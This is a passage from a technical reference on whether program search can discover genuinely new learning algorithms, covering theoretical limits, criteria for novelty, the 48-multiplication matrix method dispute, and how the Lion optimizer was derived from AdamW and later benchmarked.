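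The table would have to be very large because the constant $c_p$, which covers the time spent writing out proofs, doubles with each additional bit of proof length. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, puts it above $10^{300}$ steps.

Even without this constant, the algorithm would be little help in finding new ways to learn, because it needs an exact specification of the problem. Hutter concedes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. Nobody has a formal definition of recognising a cat, for example. We could specify "the weights with the smallest squared error on these examples", and Hutter's algorithm would search for a faster way to compute those weights. But it would reject a learning algorithm that found different weights, even if they predicted new cases better, because they would not meet the specification.

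Hutter also proves that the fastest program for a task is among the shortest that provably perform it. The short program in his proof consists of the task's specification plus his search procedure, and it is short because the search for an algorithm happens only when the program runs. The proof is therefore compatible with the resource answer, which assumes that new algorithms are longer than familiar ones.

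### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider searches that pick candidates from a finite set and receive a score for each. They proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, as long as we count only the distinct candidates each method tries. On this average, a search that moves towards better scores does no better than one that chooses at random or deliberately moves towards worse scores.

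A small example with three programs, A, B and C, shows why. Each program scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible combinations of scores. If a search tries A and gets 1, four combinations remain, and B scores 1 in two of them, as does C. If A scores 0, the odds for B and C are the same. A's score gives no information about the other two, so no rule for choosing the next program can help. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) exhaustively checked a case with four candidates and found that all 24 orders of trying them had the same average efficiency.

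All this depends on giving every assignment of scores the same weight. Later work proved that a smaller collection of problems, each equally likely, also offers no free lunch if and only if it is closed under permutation. This means that for every problem in the collection, each reshuffling of the scores among the candidates is in it too. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, note that such collections are a negligible share of all possible ones. In the example with three programs, 15 of the 255 possible collections qualify, or 6%. With four programs, 31 of 65,535 qualify, or 0.05%.

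Scores from running programs do not form such a collection. For example, the many renamed copies of a network in *AutoML-Zero*'s search space must all get the same score, apart from chance. Reshuffling the scores would give some copies a high score and others a low one, which cannot happen on a real task. A search that recognises and skips copies therefore has an advantage on every task. Related programs also often get similar scores. In the six-line program, a learning rate of 0.11 works nearly as well as 0.1.

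Wolpert and Macready anticipated this reply. They accept that real problems have structure, but argue that this justifies preferring a particular method only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the search. This is a fair demand, and for evolutionary search only experiments can meet it. *AutoML-Zero* did so for regression, but by the same argument, we can't assume that evolution's advantage there extends to other tasks.

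Wolpert and Macready also point to similar theorems about learning, which show that no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over all conceivable data. A new learning algorithm can therefore outperform others only on some kinds of data, and a search will favour algorithms that do well on the kinds in its tasks.

### Programs that never stop

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs run forever. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what a program computes, unless all programs have that property or none do.

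Learning from data is such a property. Given any program Q, we can write a new one that first runs Q and then, if Q stops, performs linear regression by gradient descent. The new program learns exactly when Q stops. A perfect test for learning would therefore also determine which programs stop, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

This rules out a perfect filter, but a search can work without one. *AutoML-Zero*'s programs are lists of at most 87 instructions without loops, so they always finish. Searches that allow loops can set a time limit. We can find out whether a program scores above 90% within an hour by running it for an hour.

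A search with a one-hour limit discards a program that needs 61 minutes. Levin's search reduces this problem by giving every program more time with each round. But no formula based on a program's length can set a limit that is always long enough, because we could use it to determine which programs stop, and no general method can do that. In practice the loss is often small, because an algorithm that is too slow to test is usually too slow to use. The exception is an algorithm that is slow on small tasks but works well on large ones.

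Rice's theorem also means that no algorithm can always determine whether two programs behave the same way. *AutoML-Zero*'s fingerprint of 20 predictions is a workable substitute, although it can be identical for two programs whose later predictions differ.

### What evolution can learn from a score

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which functions evolution can reach in a reasonable time if it sees only an overall score. In his model, an ideal function $f$ gives the right response, $+1$ or $-1$, to each combination of $n$ conditions, which are also $+1$ or $-1$. The performance of a candidate $r$ is

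$$\mathrm{Perf}(r) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability of meeting the combination $x$. A perfect candidate scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. In each generation, evolution tests a limited number of mutants on a limited sample. It moves to one that is clearly better or, if there is none, to one that is not clearly worse. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any function in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only as a polynomial in $n$ and in the accuracy required (like $n^2$, say, and unlike $2^n$).

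Valiant proved that functions of the form "these conditions are all $+1$" are evolvable when all combinations are equally likely. A mutation adds a condition, removes one or swaps one for another, so there are only about $n^2$ mutants to try. If the target is "$x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$", a possible path is:

| Candidate | Share of cases wrong | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always $+1$ | 7/8 | −0.75 |
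| $x_4$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 3/8 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 1 |

Every step raises the score. Even $x_4$, which has nothing to do with the target, helps at first because it makes the candidate output $+1$ less often.

Parity functions behave very differently, because every wrong one has a performance of 0, however close it looks to the target. A parity function is $+1$ when an odd number of the conditions it depends on are $+1$. If the target depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, a candidate that depends on only $x_1$ and $x_3$ has two of the three right. But it agrees with the target only when $x_4$ is $-1$. That happens half the time, so its performance is 0.

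The same problem arises with other kinds of candidate. The squares of a function's correlations with all the parity functions add up to one, so any candidate can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 of them. With 50 conditions there are about $10^{15}$ parity functions, so a search that measures performance to within 0.01 could need $10^{11}$ tests. A learner that sees individual examples has information that the overall score leaves out. It can treat each example as an equation and solve for the relevant conditions with little more than 50 examples.

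Valiant's proof builds on Michael Kearns's earlier work on statistical queries, a form of learning in which the learner can ask only what fraction of examples has some property. Valiant showed that everything evolvable can be learned this way. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) recounts that Vitaly Feldman then showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can learn by asking how strongly functions of its choice correlate with the target. The paper also proves that this remains true when the target moves slowly.

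As in Valiant's model, the outer loop in *AutoML-Zero* receives one number per program. But its inner loop processes individual examples, so an evolved program could solve parity tasks if it contained the equation-solving method. The outer loop would still have to find that method, and a program with only half of it would probably score no better than chance. Valiant's theorem also concerns a harder task than discovery, since evolution must be able to reach every function in a class from any starting point, while a search needs to succeed only once to discover a new learning algorithm. And the theorem does not apply to a search that examines which cases a candidate got wrong or reads the candidate's error messages.

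Valiant suggests that biological evolution gets around such limits in stages, with each stage making the next target reachable. The flawed version of gradient descent that *AutoML-Zero* passed through is a small example of such a stage. Whether such stages lead to a given algorithm depends on the tasks and the primitives, and can't be deduced from the theorem.

### Evolving programs without end

Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, studies programs that output a whole number, where a larger number means higher fitness. His mutations are much more powerful than those of *AutoML-Zero*. A mutation can be any program that takes the current program as input and writes a new one, and an $n$-bit mutation has probability $2^{-n}$. Chaitin asks how many mutations it takes to match the largest number that a program of about $N$ bits can produce. Ignoring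 constants and slowly growing factors, the answers are:

| Method | Mutations needed | For $N = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting afresh each time | $2^N$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Random mutations that build on each other | $N^2$ | 10,000 |
| Mutations chosen by hand | $N$ | 100 |

The proof uses $\Omega$, the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. Chaitin's programs contain an estimate of $\Omega$ that is too low, and a better estimate lets them produce a larger number. Mutation $M_k$ raises the estimate by $2^{-k}$. Applying $M_1$, $M_2$, $M_3$ and so on in order, and undoing any that raises the estimate above $\Omega$, gives one more correct binary digit per mutation, so $N$ digits take $N$ mutations. If mutations are chosen at random, $M_k$ comes up about once in $k$ tries, because a program needs only about $\log_2 k$ bits to specify $k$. Waiting for each mutation in order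 takes roughly $1 + 2 + \dots + N$ tries, or about $N^2/2$.

Chaitin acknowledges that this speed-up is possible only because he assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that can always detect when a program will never stop. He needs it because a mutation that overshoots produces such a program, and no computer can always detect one. He also reports that he could not show that random progress accumulates with ordinary mutations, which change a few bits at a time. He calls the work a sketch of a possible direction for a theory.

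Felipe Abrahão later removed part of the difficulty by proving a similar result for programs with a time limit, according to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021). His result gives about $n^2 (\log n)^2$ mutations for $n$ bits of complexity, but this count still leaves out the time it takes to run each one.

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) ask what evolution needs to keep producing complexity forever. They require complexity to keep rising without large drops, and they use measures that count random strings as simple, to rule out trivial cases such as a program that prints every string in order. They prove that a system can meet this standard only if it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can work out in general when it will reach a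 state adapted to its environment. If an algorithm could, the algorithm and the starting conditions would together give a short description of that moment, which would limit how complex the adapted state could be. They give Chaitin's model as an example of a system that meets the standard.

Their definition of "open-ended" is much stricter than the one used for program search. They assume infinitely many possible states, while *AutoML-Zero* has a fixed memory and a limit on the number of instructions, so its complexity has to level off eventually. It could still find something new before then, because a finite space of $10^{54}$ programs has plenty of room for algorithms that nobody has seen. Undecidability does not make discovery impossible either, but it means that there may be no way to know when a search will succeed without running it.

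None of these theorems rules out discovering new learning algorithms through program search. The enormous running times in Levin's and Hutter's bounds come from trying programs or proofs without knowing which are promising, and the no-free-lunch result assumes that there is nothing useful to know. Evolution fails to learn parity because almost-right answers score no better than wrong ones. More hardware does little to make up for missing knowledge or feedback, so the theorems count against the simplest form of the resource answer, that the same blind search will succeed once it is large enough. They leave open whether anyone can supply the knowledge and feedback that would lead a search to new algorithms.

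## What would make a machine-found algorithm new?

A computer can check a program's score, as Levin's search requires, but it has no such check for whether the program is new. Novelty depends on what people already know and on how much a method must differ from older ones to count as another method. Philosophers, award juries and patent examiners have all had to decide how much difference is enough, and they use different standards.

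### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are both novel and valuable. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever produced it, even if others had it before. An idea is H-creative (H for historical) if nobody had it before.

Chalmers's search produced the delta rule decades after people did, so the result was new to the search (P-creativity) but not new in history (H-creativity). Boden concentrates on P-creativity because she wants to explain how new ideas arise at all. Anyone who hopes for better learning algorithms needs H-creativity, since rediscovering gradient descent would not help them. A rediscovery is still evidence of what a search can do, but the evidence is weaker the more the search's designers helped.

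Newness to history is also not always clear-cut. Wiggins (2006) points out in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* that the same idea can be old in one community and new in another.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts new ideas by how they come about. Combination links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration stays within the rules of a "conceptual space", such as a musical style or a theory of molecules, and finds things that those rules allow but nobody had noticed. Transformation changes the rules, allowing ideas that were impossible before. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who gave up the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. This allowed benzene to be a ring and opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

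People who ask for algorithms that are "new in kind" seem to want transformation, but whether a step counts as transformation depends on which space we mean. Going from linear regression to a two-layer neural network transforms the space of weighted sums, because no choice of weights turns a weighted sum into such a network. In *AutoML-Zero*'s search space, both are lists of instructions, so the same step is exploration. A search with fixed primitives can never transform its own space, but it could transform the one that researchers have been working in.

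Boden concedes that there is no sharp border here. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial.

Wiggins tried to make Boden's scheme more exact by separating the rules that define a space from the rules for moving through it and the rules for evaluating what is found. In program search, these correspond to the primitives and program format, the mutation and selection procedure, and the fitness measure. He concludes that exploration can matter more than transformation, because a space may contain something valuable that the usual ways of moving through it almost never reach. This realistically describes program search when acceptable programs have densities like 1 in $10^{12}$. So an algorithm found without changing any of the rules could still be a major discovery.

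### Human-competitive results

John Koza, who did much to develop genetic programming, wanted a standard that a result could meet regardless of how it came about. *Definition of “Human-Competitive”* explains that a result does not qualify merely because researchers in machine intelligence find it interesting. The Humies, annual cash awards for evolutionary computation that began in 2004, use Koza's eight criteria. A result has to meet only one of them:

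- A: Someone patented it in the past, or it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
- B: It equals or beats a result that counted as new science when a peer-reviewed journal published it.
- C: It equals or beats an entry in an archive that an international panel of experts maintains.
- D: It is publishable as a new scientific result, whether or not a machine produced it.
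- E: It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- F: It equals or beats a result that its field considered an achievement at the time of discovery.
- G: It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- H: It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

Among the Humies criteria, only D requires a new result, while A, B and F explicitly allow old ones. *AutoML-Zero Humies competition entry*, by Real, Liang and colleagues, claimed only F and said that the project "aims to rediscover machine learning itself". It won the gold award at the 2021 Humies for matching past human achievements, so the award is not evidence that the search found anything new.

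The criteria for human-competitive results group rediscovered inventions with ones that may be new. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* gives that label to 21 results that relate to previously patented inventions. Eleven of them infringe the patents, which means that the search arrived at much the same invention. The other ten do the same job in a way that the patents do not cover. These may well be new designs, and Koza wrote in 2010 that most of the results that duplicated a patented function were novel solutions.

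### The skilled person

Patent law requires an invention to be different from everything already public and also inventive, meaning not "obvious to a person skilled in the art". Boden quotes the second requirement when discussing a three-dimensional silicon chip, designed by an AI program, that earned a patent in the early 1980s.

The requirement correctly excludes trivial changes. Perhaps nobody has published the six-line regression program with a learning rate of 0.1037, but any competent researcher could have written it. The requirement works less well when strange code has a familiar effect, as with the arctangent that lowered the learning rate in one of *AutoML-Zero*'s programs. We first have to decide whether the requirement applies to the formula or to its effect.

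What counts as obvious to patent law's imaginary skilled person also depends on the available tools. Once every researcher can run a program search overnight, anything such a search finds easily is arguably obvious. Patent examiners judge in hindsight, when a good idea tends to look simpler than it was.

### Looking for earlier work

A researcher with a promising program can start by checking whether the literature already describes its method, though failing to find it there doesn't prove that the method is new.

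In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to improve Muon, a recent algorithm for training neural networks. Muon keeps a running total of past gradients and adjusts it before each step so that no direction dominates. The agent found that rescaling the total before this adjustment improved training. It also searched for related work and found three independent papers, NorMuon, AdaMuon and Muon+, each with its own way of rescaling. It implemented two of these methods for comparison. Zimmer and colleagues decline to claim that the agent's combination of changes is new, and say that a separate publication would need a deeper search of earlier work.

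### The same rule in different notation

A search for earlier work can also fail because the older method looks different on paper. Write $w_t$ for a weight after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the gradient at that point, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\beta$ for a number between 0 and 1. Rule A keeps a running total $v$ of past gradients, in which older gradients count for less:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,v_{t+1}.$$

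Rule B has no running total. It remembers the previous weight and repeats part of the last change:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,g_t + \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Under rule A, the last change was $w_t - w_{t-1} = -\eta\,v_t$. Putting the two halves of rule A together and substituting this gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,g_t - \beta\,\eta\,v_t = w_t - \eta\,g_t + \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

which is rule B. Both are gradient descent with momentum, a method from the 1960s. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$, a starting weight of 1, no earlier movement, and gradients of 4, 2 and 1, the numbers agree:

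| Step | Gradient | Running total (A) | New weight (A) | Last change (B) | New weight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Running two rules on the same data, as *AutoML-Zero* does with its fingerprints, would reveal this match. Real and Liang truncate the predictions before comparing them, so tiny rounding differences rarely hide a match. But their search compares programs only with others it has scored, so a researcher would have to add the known methods to the comparison.

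Comparing outputs can also miss that two rules are equivalent. Suppose rule C uses $v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1 - \beta)\,g_t$ and is otherwise like rule A. At the same learning rate, its steps are half as large, so its outputs differ. Doubling its learning rate to 0.2 makes it identical to rule A. Algebra shows this immediately, but comparing outputs shows it only if someone tries that learning rate.

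Rules A and B are the same method only while the learning rate stays constant. If the learning rate drops to 0.05 at the third step, rule A gives 0.05 and rule B gives −0.05.

### Forty-eight multiplications

A dispute about multiplying matrices shows how much such conditions can matter. The school method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be used twice on 4 by 4 matrices by treating each as a 2 by 2 matrix of blocks, which takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which language models rewrite code, had found a method that takes 48.

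Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be large blocks, so the method can be applied repeatedly. For $n \times n$ matrices, the number of operations then grows as $n^{2.807}$ with 49 multiplications per step and $n^{2.792}$ with 48.

But had anyone got below 49 before? In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a way to save multiplications with the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1 + y_2)(x_2 + y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2.$$

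Each of the 16 entries of the product is a sum of four terms, so it takes two multiplications of this kind, or 32 in all. The corrections $x_1x_2$ depend only on a row of the left matrix and the corrections $y_1y_2$ only on a column of the right one, so they can be computed once and reused. This adds $4 \times 2 + 4 \times 2 = 16$ multiplications, for a total of 48. However, the identity requires that $y_2x_2 = x_2y_2$, which holds for numbers but generally not for blocks, so Winograd's method cannot replace Strassen's when applied recursively.

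The other rival result is closer to AlphaEvolve's. In November 2024, Igor Kaporin published complex-valued solutions, found by numerical fitting, of the Brent equations, the conditions that any such matrix-multiplication method must satisfy. Kaporin's *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* also reports a method with 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers. In *Number fields in fast matrix multiplication*, someone noticed that Kaporin's abstract claimed essentially the same result but could not get past a paywall to compare the two.

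AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices is different from Kaporin's, although both use 48 multiplications and both first appeared with complex numbers. Changing the coordinates of the matrices turns one multiplication method into another with the same number of multiplications. For example, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, recall that every seven-multiplication method for 2 by 2 matrices is Strassen's in other coordinates. They found coordinates in which AlphaEvolve's method needs only rational numbers. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved that no change of coordinates removes the complex numbers from Kaporin's method, so it cannot be AlphaEvolve's method in other coordinates.

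| Conditions | Multiplications | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that can swap places in a product | 48 | Winograd, 1968 |
| Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 | AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system |
| Blocks allowed, complex coefficients | 48 | Kaporin, 2024 |
| Blocks allowed, complex coefficients, different method | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| Blocks allowed, rational coefficients | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025, from AlphaEvolve's method |

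It is therefore wrong to call AlphaEvolve's method "the first method with fewer than 49 multiplications", and it seems wrong to call it "the first for complex matrices with blocks". AlphaEvolve did find a different method from Kaporin's, and people later found a rational form of it.

An engineer might have good reason to prefer one method over another even when an algebraist would call them the same. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) searched the same family for a version with smaller rounding errors. By one standard measure, the guaranteed limit on the new version's error grows as $n^{2.335}$ instead of $n^{2.628}$, and tests on random matrices confirmed the improvement. However, the new version needs about a fifth more operations on large matrices.

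### Does the new part do anything?

A program can differ from everything in the literature because it contains useless instructions. Researchers therefore remove the supposedly new part and measure what is lost. The Muon experiments are a good example because the agent had made two changes. Besides the rescaling, it added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Testing all four combinations showed how much each change contributed to lowering perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text:

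| | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | Baseline | about 2% better |
| With rescaling | about 3% better | about 5% better |

The benchmark's version of Muon lacked weight decay, so about two points of the five-point gain came from adding something Muon should already have had. A comparison is fair only if people have tuned the older methods as carefully as the new one. It should also hold resources such as memory equal. The best version used more memory than Muon, but the agent found another that needed no extra memory and kept a gain of about 4.8%.

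Removing a part can exaggerate its importance, because the rest of the program may have adapted to it during the search. A stricter test is to insert the part into a different algorithm. If it helps there too, its value doesn't depend on the original program. The discovery should also work on tasks not used in the search. Chalmers's experiments with one and 20 tasks showed why this matters. Zimmer and colleagues used one model design and one dataset, and they call their results initial directions to build on.

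The distance between a search's starting program and its result is a poor measure of novelty, though it helps in checking whether the starting program already contained the answer. *AutoML-Zero* started from empty programs and arrived at gradient descent, which was already known. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene was new, even though he only had to join the ends of a carbon chain.

Adoption is slower and less reliable evidence. Boden recalls Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for claiming that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. A good algorithm can likewise go unused, and a minor variant can spread because it comes with convenient software.

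It also matters whether people learn a principle from the find. Epoch AI warns that more computing power might produce a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications and "no mathematical insight". The learning rate that *AutoML-Zero* computed from the sine of the average weight is a small example, because it helped but nobody knows why. Such a find may be new and useful, but it gives researchers little to build on.

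### Four grades of novelty

The following scale puts these tests in order. It is this reference's own, not an established standard, and its examples come from human research.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known method | It matches an earlier method after simplification and adjustment of constants. | Momentum written as rule B instead of rule A |
| Variant | It behaves differently, but a known mechanism explains what it does. | Gradient descent with another formula for lowering the learning rate |
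| New component | It contains a mechanism that earlier work lacks. Removing the mechanism does harm, and inserting it into another algorithm helps, including on unseen tasks. | Batch normalization, when it appeared in 2015 |
| New principle | It gives people an explanation from which they can design further, quite different algorithms. | Passing errors backwards through a network to train all its layers |

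Each grade describes how new a discovery was when it was made, and applies only under stated conditions, such as "for blocks, with complex coefficients". If the evidence does not settle which grade fits, the lower one applies. The scale does not measure usefulness, since a well-chosen variant can save more computing time than a new component that few people need.

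## Which finds of symbolic search were new?

Symbolic search looks for readable formulas or programs. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presented Lion, the strongest candidate it has found without a language model. Lion is an optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The Google team included Real and Liang, who had worked on *AutoML-Zero*, but this time the team gave the search the model, the gradient and a good optimizer to start from.

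### From AdamW to Lion

The starting program was AdamW, the standard optimizer for large neural networks. For each weight $w$ with gradient $g$, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those with big gradients. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay.

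Candidate programs could combine 45 common mathematical functions in any number of lines. They had two variables for storing past information, the same number as AdamW. The search used the same kind of evolution as *AutoML-Zero*, with a population of 1,000 programs and a sample of two per cycle.

A single search ran for about 72 hours on 100 TPU V2 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others computed the same thing as a program it had already scored. Five such searches, plus another round that restarted from the best result, used about 3,000 chip-days. *AutoML-Zero* tried far more programs, but its programs trained in milliseconds, while the ones in this search could take up to 20 minutes. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) still calls the method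 inefficient, because it needed about 30,000 evaluations even with a hand-designed starting point.

Starting from AdamW made a big difference. The team scored more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. They also ran an evolutionary search that could change only AdamW's constants, with four times the computing power of a normal search. The normal search clearly beat this restricted one, so its gains came from more than tuning those constants.

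The search tasks were small versions of the real ones, which could be over 10,000 times larger. To find programs that would still work at that size, the team tested promising ones on a task about ten times larger than the search task. Only those that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. The larger tests revealed overfitting, in which a program's score kept rising in the search while its results on bigger tasks got worse. This started early in half of 50 runs, and the runs in which it started late tended to produce better optimizers.

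Apart from weight decay and some lines that turned out not to matter, the program that came through these tests works like this:

$$c = 0.899\,v + 0.101\,g, \qquad \text{direction} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2}}, \qquad v \leftarrow 1.109\,c - 0.109\,g.$$

The division by a square root is left over from AdamW, but the program now divides $c$ by its absolute value, so the result is always $+1$ or $-1$, the sign of $c$. The variable $v$, which held squared gradients in AdamW, now holds an average of the gradients themselves.

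People did the rest. They removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used, along with an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size that made no difference to quality. They replaced the division with a sign function. They also merged the two formulas for $c$ and $v$ into a single running average. Substituting one into the other gives

$$v \leftarrow 0.997\,v + 0.003\,g.$$

Chen and colleagues describe the constants as roughly 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, and they made 0.99 the default. Rounding 0.997 to 0.99 makes the average reach back about 100 steps instead of about 330, so one of Lion's two constants comes partly from the people who simplified the program.

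The finished rule is

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g,$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In one of the team's examples, this halved the number of chips needed to train an image model from 16 to 8.

### How Lion differs from older sign methods

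Using only the sign of a gradient is an old idea. Chen and colleagues cite a method from 1993 and name signSGD, published in 2018, as Lion's closest relative. The version of signSGD with momentum first updates its running average and then steps in the direction of the average's sign:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m).$$

Lion and signSGD with momentum both keep one running average of gradients and move every weight by the same amount, $\eta$, before weight decay. In Lion, $\beta_2$ sets how slowly old gradients fade from the average, and $\beta_1$ sets how much the newest gradient counts in the current step. SignSGD with momentum uses one constant for both, so the two methods are identical when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) describes Lion as a "two-timescale version" of the basic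 sign rule.

For example, suppose a weight of 1 with $m = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.01$ and no weight decay receives an unusual gradient of −6, then an ordinary gradient of 1.

| Method | Step 1: value whose sign decides | Weight | Step 2: value whose sign decides | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | −0.15 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Sign momentum, $\beta = 0.99$ | 0.435 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Sign momentum, $\beta = 0.9$ | −0.15 | 1.01 | −0.035 | 1.02 |

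For Lion, the value that sets the direction of the first step is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-6) = -0.15$, so the weight goes up. The stored average only falls from 0.5 to 0.435, and the weight comes back down in the next step. Sign momentum with a long memory moves the weight down despite the unusual gradient, while with a short memory it moves the weight up in both steps, even though the second gradient points the other way.

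Chen and colleagues tested whether Lion's second constant matters by training image classifiers with sign momentum, which has only one constant, at two settings. Sign momentum did worse than AdamW on both models tested. On the smaller model, Lion reached 79.46% accuracy on ImageNet, AdamW 78.89%, and sign momentum 78.23% and 78.19%. On the larger model, Lion reached 80.77%, AdamW 80.12%, and sign momentum 79.54% and 79.90%.

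But these tests leave out a closer relative. Nesterov momentum, a technique from the 1980s, also gives the newest gradient extra weight by mixing it with the average that already contains it. Lion's formula can take the same form. If $m'$ is the average after the update, then solving for the old average and substituting gives

$$c = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\,m' + \left(1 - \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right) g.$$

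Nesterov momentum gives the updated momentum $m'$ the weight $\beta_2$, so Lion with $\beta_1 = \beta_2^2$ is exactly sign descent with Nesterov momentum. For $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the Nesterov value of $\beta_1$ is about 0.98. Lion's default $\beta_1$ of 0.9 gives the newest gradient about five times as much weight as this value would. But for language models the team chose $\beta_1 = 0.95$ and $\beta_2 = 0.98$, which is close to the Nesterov value of 0.96. In language modeling, the most commercially important setting, Lion is therefore very close to a combination of two known techniques.

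### The gains reported in 2023

Chen and colleagues tested Lion on far more tasks than they used in the search. These are some of their results, including weaker ones:

| Task | Standard optimizer | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same with heavily altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet, older convolutional network (ResNet-50) | 76.34% | 76.45% |
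| ImageNet without training on its labels (BASIC-L) | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation, FID score (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average over 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The BASIC-L result was two points above the previous record. On one huge image collection, Lion matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the computing power. It also trained language models of up to 731 million weights up to twice as fast on two academic datasets. On a much larger dataset, though, language models trained with Lion had the same perplexity throughout training as those trained with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that needs less memory. The team acknowledged that perplexity is arguably a more reliable measure than the task scores. They expected Lion to have no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples. They also reported that Google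 was already using Lion in a model for search advertising.

Chalmers's rules from 1990 were tested only on small tasks. Lion worked on models and kinds of data that its search never used, so it has been shown to generalize more widely than any earlier find of this kind. It is less clear whether Lion improves on AdamW.

### How Lion fared in later comparisons

*The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) trained many language models with Lion, and none did better than one trained with carefully tuned AdamW. The paper's main purpose was to promote a rival optimizer, but two broader comparisons reached similar conclusions in 2025.

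In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models. They tuned every setting of each optimizer in turn until no change helped. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training a small model twice as fast, a gain as large as many new optimizers had claimed. Lion needed different settings from AdamW, and worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 rather than about 0.1. With both tuned, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and occasionally a little better, but it fell further behind as models grew to 520 million weights, the largest size at which the team tested it.

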